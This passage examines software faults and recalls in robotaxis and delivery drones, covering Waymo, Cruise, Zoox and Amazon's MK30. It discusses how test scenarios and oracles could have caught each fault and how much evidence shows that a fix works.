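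In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had again entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November it filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, as reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company said it was still working on the remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from these events. The June update therefore did not solve the wider problem, although it may have fixed the specific situations Waymo had identified.

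Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over how its cars behave at junctions where a police officer directs traffic. A car had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles and describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A simulated lorry passing between the car and the officer would test whether the software keeps following an instruction when the officer is out of sight. Waymo completed this update on 6 November, too recently for fleet data to provide much evidence of whether it works.

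### A collision without an agreed fault

Some accidents lead to an investigation even when there is no obvious software error. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed.

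By the standard of the UNECE driver model, the car may have done nothing wrong. But the result also depends on its speed before the child appeared. For a given braking distance and deceleration, the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds is constant. If the car was still doing 6 mph when it hit the child, then with the same braking over the same distance it would have stopped in time from:

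√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

Driving just over 1 mph slower might therefore have prevented the collision. A simulation that starts when the child appears cannot show whether the specification should require the software to slow down more beside parked cars near a school, because the car's speed is already fixed by then.

### Cruise's pedestrian-dragging crash

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to about 7 mph. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and explained in its recall report that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact.

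The case combined an unfamiliar situation, a wrong classification and a gap in the specification, which let the car move without first ruling out that somebody was underneath it. Few testers would have thought of a pedestrian thrown from one vehicle into the path of another, but they didn't need to foresee any of the enormous number of ways a person could end up under a car. They could have started a simple scenario immediately after the collision, with a dummy under a stationary car, and checked whether the car stayed still.

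The investigation also depended on what Cruise disclosed. The company's report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The California State Assembly says Cruise is the only company to have lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

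Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay still after such a collision. It estimated that the original fault could have led to a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, Cruise would have needed to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to show on the road that the new software had a lower rate. It never collected this evidence, because its driverless service did not resume and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Track tests with a dummy could show that the car now stays still in the situations tested, but not that it recognises every trapped person.

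### Zoox's lane crossings

Repairs to frequent faults are much easier to check. In December 2025, Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled the software in 332 vehicles because they sometimes crossed the centre line near junctions or blocked pedestrian crossings. The company noticed the problem in August, when one of its cars made a wide right turn and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. It then searched its driving data and found 62 such incidents between 26 August and 5 December, none of which caused a collision.

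That is about 0.61 incidents a day. If the cars kept driving the same amount on similar streets and the incidents were independent, five days without an incident would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Cruise would have needed at least 30 million miles for equally strong evidence about its repair.

The software produced a wrong output in ordinary conditions, and a test scenario with a right turn or a queue at a junction could have triggered the fault. The test oracle would have had to check for crossed lane markings as well as collisions, because a test that checked only for collisions would have passed all 62 incidents. Zoox said that many of the manoeuvres were common among human drivers, so comparing its cars' paths with human ones might also have missed the problem.

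### Amazon's delivery drones

Two Amazon Prime Air MK30 drones crashed within minutes of each other at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024, the month after the model began delivering parcels in Arizona. According to NTSB records that Bloomberg reported in May 2025, the drones' lidar gave false height readings in light rain. The software then registered the drones as landed and switched off their motors at about 200 feet (60 m). Without air resistance, a drone would fall from that height in 3.5 seconds, which leaves a remote operator almost no time to help.

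A software change had reportedly made the MK30's lidar more likely to give false readings in rain. Amazon's earlier drone had also used switches that closed when it touched the ground, but the MK30 did not have them. Amazon disputed that removing the switches had caused the crashes.

The lidar gave a false reading in weather the drone was meant to handle, but conventional landing logic stopped the motors. Engineers could have tested that logic without simulating rain, by feeding it a lidar height of zero during a simulated flight at 60 m and checking whether the motors kept running. A simple defence is to require a second, independent sign of landing. For example, a height of 60 m from satellite positioning would have contradicted the lidar.

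Amazon suspended drone deliveries in January 2025. The company said it did so because it had discovered that dust could also disturb the height readings, not because of the crashes. It changed the height-sensing system and resumed deliveries in spring, after the Federal Aviation Administration approved the change. Showing that the change works would require repeated flights in rain and dust and tests with deliberately false readings, since even a large number of dry-weather deliveries would add little evidence.

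Two more MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025, and the NTSB investigated. Amazon found no fault in the drones, resumed flights within days and introduced more thorough visual checks for cranes and other moving obstructions along its routes. Like Waymo's changes to its maps, this was a change to operations. It reduces the chance that a drone meets an unexpected crane, but does not make the drone better at detecting one. A pre-deployment scenario could have included an unmapped crane, which has a thin boom and cables, unlike the solid boxes used as obstacles in the drone competition. A second simulated drone on the same route would also have tested whether the first collision stopped later flights.

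### How selection affects these cases

These faults became known partly because someone could observe them. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, but no similar network records robotaxis that pass too close to cyclists. School-bus violations may therefore be overrepresented among the known faults.

The cases also lack a comparison with human drivers. In the Austin incident of 12 January, a Waymo car and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the stopped bus. This does not show whether robotaxis or human drivers pass stopped buses more often, because nobody has published how many stopped buses each group encountered. Comparing companies by their number of recalls has the same problem, and a company that reports minor faults promptly may have more recalls than one that does not look for them.

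Developers had to choose test scenarios from many thousands of candidates without knowing that the stopped bus, the flooded lane and the missing crane would matter, though nearly all the situations look easy to write down as scenarios in hindsight. Recall reports also leave out the faults that testing caught. If one test suite catches 990 of 1,000 faults and another catches 10 of 20, both leave ten faults for the public to discover, and the recall reports could look identical. Only the developers' records of faults corrected before release could distinguish the two suites.
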